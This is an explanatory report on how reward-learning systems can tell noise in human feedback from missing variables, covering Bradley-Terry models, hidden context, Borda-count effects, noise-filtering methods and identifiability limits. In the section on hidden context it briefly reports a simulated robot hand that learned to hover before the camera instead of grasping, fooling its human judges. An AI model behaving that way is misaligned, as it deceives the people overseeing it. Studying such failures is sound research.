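# Noise or a Missing Variable? How Learning Systems Can Interpret Inconsistent Human Feedback

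## What is the difference between noisy feedback and a missing variable?

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's judgments of their behaviour. For example, a chatbot developer may show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or someone working beside a robot arm may push it away from a glass. The people giving the feedback are *operators*, and the system that uses it to infer what they want is the *learner*. The usual procedure for large language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps. Developers collect feedback on a model's outputs, fit a second model (the *reward model*) to imitate the feedback, and train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

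Human feedback is usually inconsistent. Two operators may pick different answers to the same question, and one operator who sees the same pair twice may pick differently the second time. Some of this variation is *noise*, meaning it happens by chance, as when an operator's attention slips or two answers are nearly tied. Some of it comes from a *missing variable*, a cause that the learner has no record of, such as the operator being in a hurry or working from a different instruction sheet. A learner that mistakes one for the other can end up with the wrong idea of what people want.

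### From feedback to scores

Most learners begin by turning feedback into a score for each option. This is simple for numerical ratings, since ordinary regression can fit scores to them directly. Other feedback needs more interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten types, including rankings, corrections, advice about actions and plain language.

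Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting nearly all of these kinds of feedback as choices. The learner needs to know which options the person was choosing among and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. In a comparison, both are obvious because the options are the two behaviours on display. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. Each push corresponds to the robot's planned path, bent to pass through the position it was pushed to. The learner concludes that the path from the actual push probably scores higher than the paths other pushes would have produced. An order such as "do not go over the water" stands for the set of paths that obey it. Even switching the robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it continue.

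Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the scheme. Except in explicit comparisons, the learner never observes the options the person passed over. It has to assume what they were, and a wrong assumption distorts the scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model and beta

People do not follow their own scores exactly, so the learner also needs a rule for how often the lower-scoring option wins. The standard rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

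$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two options, and $\beta$ (beta) is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how closely choices follow the scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. When beta is 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A leads by one point, and about 0.9 if A leads by 2.2 points.

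To fit the model, the learner looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If A beats B in 90 of 100 comparisons and no other data bear on the pair, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2. A language model's reward model computes the scores from the text of the prompt and the answer. When the score is a weighted sum of features of that text, the fitting is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model is popular because it yields a simple loss function for training, and that this does not mean it captures every source of variation in preferences.

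Choices become less random as beta increases. In Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter*, which writes $\mu$ for beta, every option is equally likely when beta is zero, and the higher-scoring option always wins when beta is infinite. Other authors use the inverse of beta, called a noise scale or "temperature", where higher means more random. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature, which halves beta, lowers a simulated labeller's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

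But halving the gap between the scores would have had exactly the same effect. Multiply every score by ten, divide beta by ten, and every choice probability stays where it was. The data therefore fix only the product of beta and the scores, and the common remedy is to set beta to 1 and let the scores carry the scale. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, do the same with the noise scale in their version of the model. Beta becomes something one can estimate only when something else pins down the scale of the scores. A robot's designer might restrict the objectives it considers to a fixed range, for example, or several annotators might share one set of scores while each has a beta of their own. Liu and colleagues describe this second arrangement as a common way of modelling differences in reliability. (The letter also appears in direct preference optimization,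 a training method that does without a separate reward model. There it is the strength of a penalty on drifting away from the starting model, an unrelated quantity.)

The derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula suggests that a low beta may reflect the learner's limitations rather than a careless operator. Bradley and Terry wrote the model as a ratio of strengths, and Luce later derived it from axioms about choice. McFadden, in Li and Xu's account, derived it from random utility. Suppose that an option's appeal on a given occasion is its score plus a random term, and that the person takes whichever option appeals more. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the Bradley-Terry formula follows, and the spread of the random term is the inverse of beta.

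So the random term has to include everything that influenced the choice but is not in the score, and beta reflects all of it, whether or not it was random. The econometric review *Dissecting the random component of utility* notes that unobserved differences between people are only one component of the variability that choice models leave unexplained. It also reviews evidence that the size of the random component is unlikely to be constant across people, times or places, although the basic model assumes that it is.

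Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe an example of this absorption in robotics in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm because they want the cup close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance to the table. The pushes look poorly chosen under every objective the robot can represent, so its estimate of beta comes out low, even though the person is perfectly consistent. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) therefore reinterprets beta as confidence that the robot's features can explain what people do.

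Fixing beta at a high value does not avoid the problem. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a higher assumed beta makes a learner more confident, but if the human then makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood the learner assigns to the true scores falls exponentially with that beta.

### Where noise ends

*Noise* is variation in feedback that no recordable variable would help to predict. A *missing variable* is something that systematically affects the feedback but is not among the learner's inputs. It need not change what the operator wants. For example, fatigue might leave an operator's preferences unchanged but make their choices more random, which amounts to a change in beta. Fatigue would still be a missing variable if nobody recorded it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human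 Feedback* (2025) models such cases by letting the scale that governs an annotator's reliability depend on recorded facts about the annotator's context. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model is the special case where that scale is constant.

Whether a variable is missing depends on what a given learner has as input. Suppose an operator always prefers the short answer on working days and the long one at weekends, and the comparisons are spread evenly over the week. A learner without the dates finds the short answer winning five times in seven, fits a score gap of about 0.9, and represents the operator as having a mild and rather unreliable preference for brevity. If each record includes the date, the same choices become perfectly predictable, so the apparent noise was signal that depended on a variable missing from the learner's input.

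Statisticians have long drawn a similar distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with a question about Swahili. Someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but a dictionary would answer the Swahili question, while no available information would settle the toss. In another of their examples, two classes of data points overlap when the learner sees only one feature, so nobody could classify the points in the overlap with certainty, but adding a second feature separates the classes completely. They conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting in which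 the learner works.

More data of the same sort would not have helped with those overlapping classes. *JUCAL* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The rule holds on average, but not in every case. In the paper's example, the features recorded so far make the sale of a property look almost impossible. Adding the fact that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability towards one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A newly recorded variable can thus make some individual judgments look noisier even while it improves prediction overall.

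A missing variable looks aleatoric by the usual test, which asks whether more data would remove the uncertainty. Another million undated comparisons would leave the weekend operator just as puzzling, though not to someone who knew the date. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the usual test is at fault and identifies a kind of epistemic uncertainty that only a change in where the data come from can remove. That seems only to restate the practical advice, but the advice is right, because collecting a different sort of record can resolve a missing variable but not noise.

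The definition of noise depends on what is "recordable", which varies with budgets, instruments and privacy rules. Even the coin toss is random only to observers who cannot measure the throw. This vagueness is tolerable for a learning system, because the useful question is whether a variable its designers could collect would improve its predictions.

### Hidden context, a broader term

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model does not receive the user's income, so training on the pooled feedback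 teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even to the students who need it.

They trace hidden context to four sources:

- **Partial observability.** The operator can see something that the learner cannot, such as the day of the week.
- **Multiple objectives.** Developers merge comparisons that operators made by different criteria. One well-known Anthropic dataset has a part in which people judged answers by helpfulness and another in which they judged by harmlessness.
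- **Diverse people.** Many annotators with different preferences contribute to the data, and the reward model does not know who made which comparison.
- **Irrational or noisy decisions.** The operator misjudges the options, in a patterned way or at random.

Casper and colleagues use the term "partial observability" for the reverse situation, in which the human lacks information. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object instead of grasping it, because the people judging flat images could not tell the difference.

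The last item on the list makes hidden context broader than "missing variable". In the formal model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, an option $a$ has a utility $u(a, z)$ that depends on the hidden context $z$. Once $z$ is fixed, the operator always picks the option with the higher utility and chooses at random only when there is a tie. All the apparent randomness in the data comes from averaging over $z$. Momentary errors of judgment therefore have to be part of $z$ too, as a fresh random draw added to each option's utility. This lets the theorems cover every source at once, but no one could record such a draw and use it to predict the next choice, so it is noise rather than a missing variable. Systematic irrationality can be predicted from something recordable. If operators reliably favour whichever answer appears first, the order of presentation is a missing variable for any learner that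 does not receive it.

### Two hundred operators

Noisy feedback and a missing variable can produce the same evidence. In a hypothetical case, 200 operators each compare the same two answers to the same question once. One answer is short and the other is detailed, and 140 operators choose the detailed one. The learner sees only these choices. At least three different situations could have produced them.

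In the *same-odds world*, every operator chooses the detailed answer with probability 0.7. The operators do not differ in any relevant way, so all their disagreement is noise.

In the *hurry world*, half the operators are short of time and choose the detailed answer with probability 0.5, while the other half, who have time to read, choose it with probability 0.9. Hurry is a missing variable here, and the choices within each group are also noisy.

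In the *two-camps world*, 70% of the operators would always choose the detailed answer and 30% never would. There is no noise, and the missing variable is which camp an operator belongs to.

In both worlds, the expected number of choices for the detailed answer is about 140 out of 200, so the learner may not be able to tell from the count alone which world it is in.

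## What goes wrong when a missing variable is treated as noise?

A learner that sees 140 of 200 operators choose the detailed answer fits the same gap between the scores, ln(140/60) or about 0.85, whether the split came from noise or a missing variable. This wouldn't matter if the learner only had to forecast the next 200 votes. But developers then train another model to maximise the scores, assuming that a higher score means a better answer for the people concerned. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out when that assumption is correct, and it can fail badly when a variable is missing.

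### Scores as a vote count

Their first result (Theorem 3.1) is that Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that bears the name of the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

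The proof starts from the best fit, where raising or lowering any one option's score no longer helps. In the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when the option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the options that win more often on average must receive the higher scores. The proof doesn't require people to choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, though the early versions all assumed that the model was correct.

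The theorem assumes that a reward model can set each answer's score independently, but real reward models use one set of parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this constraint can lead a model to rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

The natural alternative to Borda count is *expected utility*, which averages how much an option is worth to each person. Borda count also averages over people, but it first replaces each person's utilities with percentile ranks among the options (Proposition 3.5). If a student ranks an answer first, it counts the same whether it determines if they can afford college or they just find it slightly better worded.

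### When the confusion is harmless

Suppose an option's utility on a given occasion is its average utility plus a deviation. According to Theorem 3.2, if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the learned scores rank the options in the same order as their expected utilities. The theorem also requires that small differences between deviations be possible. Under these conditions, when two options are compared, the one with the higher average is more likely to be chosen. It is also at least as likely as the other to be chosen over any third option. The deviations need not follow the Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley-Terry formula.

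Ordinary slips of attention plausibly come close to this, and in experiments they do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804. Replacing half of them lowered it to 0.757.

However, the theorem depends on the pattern of the variation, not its origin. A missing variable could satisfy the condition, for instance if operators' private tastes varied as widely for one answer as for any other. Noise could also violate the condition. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that inattention only rescales the Bradley-Terry scores if it is equally common on every pair, but can reverse the ranking if it is more common on some pairs than on others.

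### The college-aid example in numbers

In the college-aid example, one answer mentions the Pell Grant and the other does not. Take 80% of the students to be from high-income families, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. The utilities that follow are invented. Reading about the grant costs each high-income student 1 unit and brings each of the others a gain of 10, so the average effect is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

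per student. Every student votes honestly and without error, and the grant answer loses by 80% to 20%. The learner scores it about 1.39 points below the other answer, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

Theorem 3.2 does not apply here because the deviations differ between the options. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone, while mentioning it is worth 2.2 less than its average to most students and 8.8 more to the rest. A learner that treats the minority's votes as noise in effect assumes that those students could as easily have voted the other way.

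Recording income would correct the ranking and also let the chatbot mention the grant only to low-income students. This would gain the students an average of 2.0 units each, compared with 1.2 if the chatbot always mentioned the grant and nothing if it never did.

Less reliable voters would have produced a better result. Suppose each student follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, where a lower beta means more random choices. The grant answer gets about 42% of the votes when beta is 1, but about 53% when beta is 0.1, so it wins. When choices are very random, a student's chance of voting for an option rises almost in proportion to how much more they value it. The vote share then partly reflects how strongly students feel, whereas reliable votes show only which option each student prefers.

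Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived a general bound on this effect. With utilities between 0 and 1, they studied the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. If each user supplies one comparison and beta is 5, every method has some population for which this ratio is at least 2.5, and the bound grows with beta. Standard RLHF can do much worse when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, and its ratio may grow exponentially.

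These are worst cases, and a typical population may fare better. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) analyses RLHF with a cap on the learned rewards and defends it as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Work on learning from demonstrations also suggests that worst cases may be untypical. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to an enormous error in the inferred objective, but their proof uses a person who is biased at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the error in the objective is at most proportional to the error in the model. This bound is reassuring when the human model is nearly right, which it isn't if the learner ignores the reason for a fifth of the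 votes.

### When every majority is right

One might blame the college-aid result on the majority, which voted against the option with the higher average. Proposition 3.3 rules out that diagnosis. In the counterexample behind it, the majority backs the option with the higher expected utility in every pairing, and the learner still gets the order wrong:

| Option | Worth to people | Expected utility | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
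|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.65 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.25 |

Everyone who values B at only 1 values A at 0. B ranks above A because it beats C so often, even though A beats B directly and is worth more than twice as much on average.

Adding near-duplicate answers can also change the ranking. If two answers nearly identical to B are added and each ties with B, B's average falls to 0.575 while A's stays at 0.60. A now ranks first, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially relevant to language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of one answer.

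Theorem 3.4 shows that no algorithm can recover expected utility from these comparisons in every case. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In a second population, the other option is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so an algorithm that sees only the votes must return the same ranking for both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

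Expected utility is not the only defensible standard. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over polarising ones, which might suit a chatbot with millions of users, though critics say it favours blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who treats the disagreement as noise does not know there is a choice to make, and gets Borda count by default.

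### An incentive to misreport

Borda count also rewards tactical voting. Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three answers. Three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins seven of its ten comparisons, A wins six and C wins two. If two of A's supporters falsely report that they prefer C to B, B drops to five wins and A comes first with six.

Paid annotators may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but people who will have to use the product have more. The learner cannot distinguish their false reports from honest ones, and the motive behind them is another missing variable. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences can also be manipulated, and that with one of them, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the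 trained system almost worthless to the group.

### Cleaning away the minority

A developer who believes the disagreement is noise may also try to remove it. Noise-robust training methods generally assume that each item has one true label and that the recorded label differs from it with some probability. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) puts that probability below one half and attributes the mismatches to "cognitive errors and social biases".

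The correction is then simple arithmetic. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a formula that, when flips are equally likely in both directions, reduces to

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

where $e$ is the flip rate. Apply it to the college-aid votes with a flip rate of 20%, and the 80% majority becomes (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%. The low-income students have turned into a labelling error.

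Like *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), *CleanRM* estimates a separate flip rate for each item instead of one for the whole dataset, which is more realistic about where mistakes occur. But it still assumes that every item has a single true label. One of its examples compares an answer full of practical help with a more empathetic one. It treats annotators who value emotional support as departing from the "true preference", although the paper concedes that neither criterion is universally dominant. In this report's terms, the criterion is a missing variable. Because flip rates generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, the method also needs a small set of clean labels, for example from expert audits, and whoever supplies those labels decides which criterion counts as true.

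*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generation, is more open about aiming to find the label that fits the general public and reduce the influence of minority preferences. Other researchers have argued for years that disagreement between annotators can reflect ambiguity or differing values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) recounts.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *CleanRM*, estimates how much feedback is at stake. The researchers ran public preference datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with what a trained classifier predicts. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The researchers treat these shares as estimates of noise. Their training method leaves out a similar share of the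 data, dropping the labels that clash with those of similar texts.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset pools helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, so at least one variable, the criterion each annotator applied, is known to be missing. That can't explain everything Cleanlab flagged, because the prompts in the two parts differ enough for a model to infer the criterion fairly often. The competing answer may be another missing variable, since Cleanlab's method scores answers one at a time, whereas the original annotators compared two. A mediocre answer may have won against a bad one and lost to a good one, and a model without access to the competing answer could classify one of those results as an error.

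Nobody knows what fraction of the flagged labels is systematic. If it were a quarter, a filter that removed everything flagged in HH-RLHF would discard about 31,000 sound judgments. Consistent minorities would lose a disproportionate share of their votes, because the filter removes labels that disagree with those on similar texts. A reward model trained on the filtered data would still look more accurate when tested on data cleaned in the same way. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on clean labels being more consistent across similar texts than noisy ones. Their experiments show large improvements, but on labels they had flipped themselves, in the three datasets with few flags.

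In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF according to the length of the answers, which created a bias towards short ones. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noise, did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization, which has no such protection. This shows that noise-robust training can backfire when the errors have a common cause, but the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of pattern, so it doesn't show that such training fails in general.

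### The opposite error

Random errors in feedback also harm a learner that takes every vote at face value, so it is right to discount them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on randomly flipped labels with a model trained on clean ones. With ordinary direct preference optimization, the win rate against the clean-label model was 45.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. With the paper's noise-aware method, the win rate stayed above 53% throughout.

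Looking for missing variables where there are none can also lead to mistakes. If a developer divides the 200 operators of the same-odds world, where all disagreement is noise, into two halves by an irrelevant trait, such as whether their birthday falls on an even date, the halves will differ by 13 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. A developer who tries twenty unrelated traits has about a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that large. Acting on that gap would mean giving two groups different answers for no reason.

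Subdividing also leaves fewer labels in each group. With 200 votes, the standard error of a 70% share is about 3 percentage points. Splitting the operators into ten groups of 20 raises it to about 10 points in each group, enough to hide most real differences. But a gap that arose by chance will probably disappear in the next batch of votes, so a developer who has kept all the feedback can discover the mistake. If a filter has deleted the dissenting votes, the developer has much less data to check.

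## Can choices alone reveal which of the two it is?

Single, anonymous votes on one pair of answers can't separate noise from a missing variable, however many votes a developer collects. Suppose the developer draws each of the 200 operators at random from a large pool. In the same-odds world, each vote goes to the detailed answer with probability 0.7. The probability is the same in the hurry world (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7) and in the two-camps world (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7). The number of votes for the detailed answer therefore has the same distribution in all three worlds, with an expected count of 140 and about 95% of samples between 127 and 153.

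No statistical test on such votes can tell the two worlds apart. A test that returns "noise" 80% of the time in the same-odds world also returns "noise" 80% of the time in the two-camps world, where that answer is wrong. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that every such test has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds, so its worst-case error rate is no better than that of a coin toss.

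They also work out exactly how much the votes leave open. Count a vote for the detailed answer as +1 and a vote for the short one as −1, so that the average vote, $\mu$, is 0.4. Each operator also has a personal average, the one they would show over many votes. The variance of these personal averages, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement between people. It is 0 in the same-odds world, 0.16 in the hurry world (if the same people are always in a hurry) and 0.84 in the two-camps world. A third quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of responses in which the operator has no preference but the form demands a choice. The votes determine $\mu$, and every combination of the other two is possible as long as

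$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

With $\mu$ at 0.4, lasting disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the responses may reflect no preference. The 60% case is a fourth possibility, the *coin-toss world*, where 40% of operators always choose the detailed answer and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. The detailed answer again gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the votes. The calculation assumes that indifferent operators pick each answer equally often. If they tend to click on whichever answer comes first, even $\mu$ becomes unreliable.

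Comparing more pairs of answers is not enough to tell noise from a missing variable. Whatever share of the votes each answer wins against each other answer, identical operators who each voted once, at random with those odds, would produce the same data. Often, lasting differences between operators could also explain the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a random draw to each option's utility to represent errors of judgment, but that draw could equally represent an operator's lasting personal taste. If each operator votes only once, the two descriptions predict the same data. To tell them apart, a developer has to assume something about the form that noise takes or collect a different kind of data.

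### How an omitted variable becomes noise

Even a strong assumption about noise may not be enough. Suppose that operators compare a detailed and a short answer to many different questions, and that an operator chooses the detailed one whenever

$$b\,x + h + \varepsilon > 0$$

Here $x$ is how much more accurate the detailed answer is, $b$ is the weight operators give to accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term $h$ is the effect of the operator's spare time, positive for people with time to read and negative for people in a hurry. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and is independent of the other terms. If the learner has a record of $h$, the probability that an operator chooses the detailed answer is $\Phi(bx + h)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a *probit* model, which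 resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

Now remove $h$ from the records. The sum of two independent normal variables is itself normal, and their variances add, so $h + \varepsilon$ behaves like a single noise term with variance $1 + s^2$. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

$$P(\text{detailed} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,x}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

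This is another probit model, with a smaller weight on accuracy. The coefficients of any further variables would shrink by the same factor, 0.71 when $s = 1$ and 0.45 when $s = 2$. With $b$ and $s$ both equal to 1, an operator with an average amount of time chooses a detailed answer that is one unit more accurate 84% of the time, but across all operators the share is 76%. A learner without $h$ perfectly fits this share and the shares at every other level of accuracy, so a test would find no leftover pattern.

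Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, credits this argument to Yatchew and Griliches (1985). The shrinkage surprises people used to linear regression, where leaving out a variable unrelated to the others does not bias their coefficients. It occurs even in randomised trials, where random assignment makes the treatment independent of everything the researchers left out. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) gives the same factor for trials analysed with a probit model.

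An omitted variable imitates noise exactly only when both are normal. Reward models usually assume logistic noise, and adding a normal variable to logistic noise gives a slightly different curve. Cramer measured the difference by simulating samples of 3,000 choices. Leaving out a normal variable shrank the remaining coefficient from 1 to 0.66, while the formula predicted about 0.70. When the omitted variable took only two values, each half the time, the coefficient fell to 0.61. A large enough dataset could in principle reveal such discrepancies, but only to someone already sure that the noise was logistic, and Cramer calls assumptions of this sort "a matter of convenience, not of conviction".

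In the same simulations, leaving out one variable hardly changed the other's average effect on the probability of a choice. So a learner can still forecast how many more votes a more accurate answer will get. But it would be wrong to treat the smaller coefficient as a sign that people are erratic or don't care much about accuracy.

### Weak preferences or erratic choices

The shrinkage is easy to misread because choices determine only the product of the scores and beta, in both probit and Bradley-Terry models. Suppose a developer fits separate models to two groups of operators and finds a weight on accuracy of 1.0 among experts and 0.5 among crowd workers. The crowd workers may care half as much about accuracy. They may care just as much but choose with twice as much random variation. Or they may match the experts in both respects, but an unrecorded factor with a standard deviation of about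 1.7 on this scale affects only the crowd workers' votes. The two weights fit all three explanations equally well. For this reason, Cramer warns against comparing coefficients across analyses with different amounts of unexplained variation.

Ratios of weights within a group are safer to compare. If the weights on accuracy and brevity are 1.0 and 0.4 among the experts, and 0.5 and 0.2 among the crowd workers, the two groups make the same trade-off. If the crowd workers' weights are instead 0.5 and 0.4, they give accuracy less importance relative to brevity than the experts do, and no amount of independent noise would produce that difference.

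In work on language models, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not assume that its fitted scale measures annotation noise, since disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference. In robotics, Bobu and colleagues use a low beta as a warning that the robot lacks a feature, but they acknowledge that the warning can fail. Even when a person wants something the robot can't represent, their current input may fit one of the robot's other possible objectives fairly well, with only slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible objectives grows.

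### Preferences and irrationality

Beta is usually assumed to be positive, but reversing its sign and the sign of every score leaves the product of beta and each score unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. An operator who usually picks the short answer may like short answers, or may dislike them and usually choose what they dislike. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, although the second sounds absurd.

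In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this into a general argument. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any dataset contains.

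Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. An observer who tries to serve the person's wishes can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever the observer does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

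One might hope to exclude silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few more lines are enough for any of these accounts:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
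- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants never to do what they are doing, and is perfectly *irrational*.

A sensible account has to be longer because it must specify the person's mistakes. It would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay, and why that influence is stronger for chocolate than for wine. And for any sensible account, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and the planner is reversed.

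The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples rather than a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But the first theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out. To do so, they must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would determine the rest. One attempt they consider promising starts from a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. That beta is positive is also a normative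 assumption, and hardly anyone would object to it.

The argument also doesn't rule out searching for missing variables. A dated record of an operator's votes can show whether the day of the week predicts them, without any theory of what the operator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the further question of whether the operator wants something different at weekends or just makes different mistakes.

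### Two options or three

If the developer assumes a form for the noise, what choices can reveal depends on the kind of comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies a population in which each person scores answers by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ from person to person. Each person makes one choice, following the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two options. The question is whether choices from an unlimited number of such people would reveal how the weights are distributed.

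Choices between two options cannot distinguish noise from a missing variable. If half the people have certain weights and the other half have the exact opposite, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever the weights are, so strong disagreement looks the same as complete indifference. Three options are enough, even if people only pick their favourite and don't rank the other two. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from a 2012 econometrics proof by Fox and co-authors.

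A third option helps, as the running example shows. Suppose there is also an answer of medium length, and everyone who likes detail ranks the answers detailed, medium, short. In the two-camps world, the other 30% rank them in reverse. In the coin-toss world, the other 60% pick at random.

| Choice | Two-camps world | Coin-toss world |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed over short | 70% | 70% |
| Detailed over medium | 70% | 70% |
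| Medium over short | 70% | 70% |
| Favourite of the three (detailed / medium / short) | 70% / 0% / 30% | 60% / 20% / 20% |

In a pairwise comparison, operators with exactly opposite preferences cancel out, so 30% on each side look the same as 60% who don't care. A three-way choice can distinguish the two groups, because operators with opposite preferences both avoid the medium answer, while indifferent operators pick it a third of the time.

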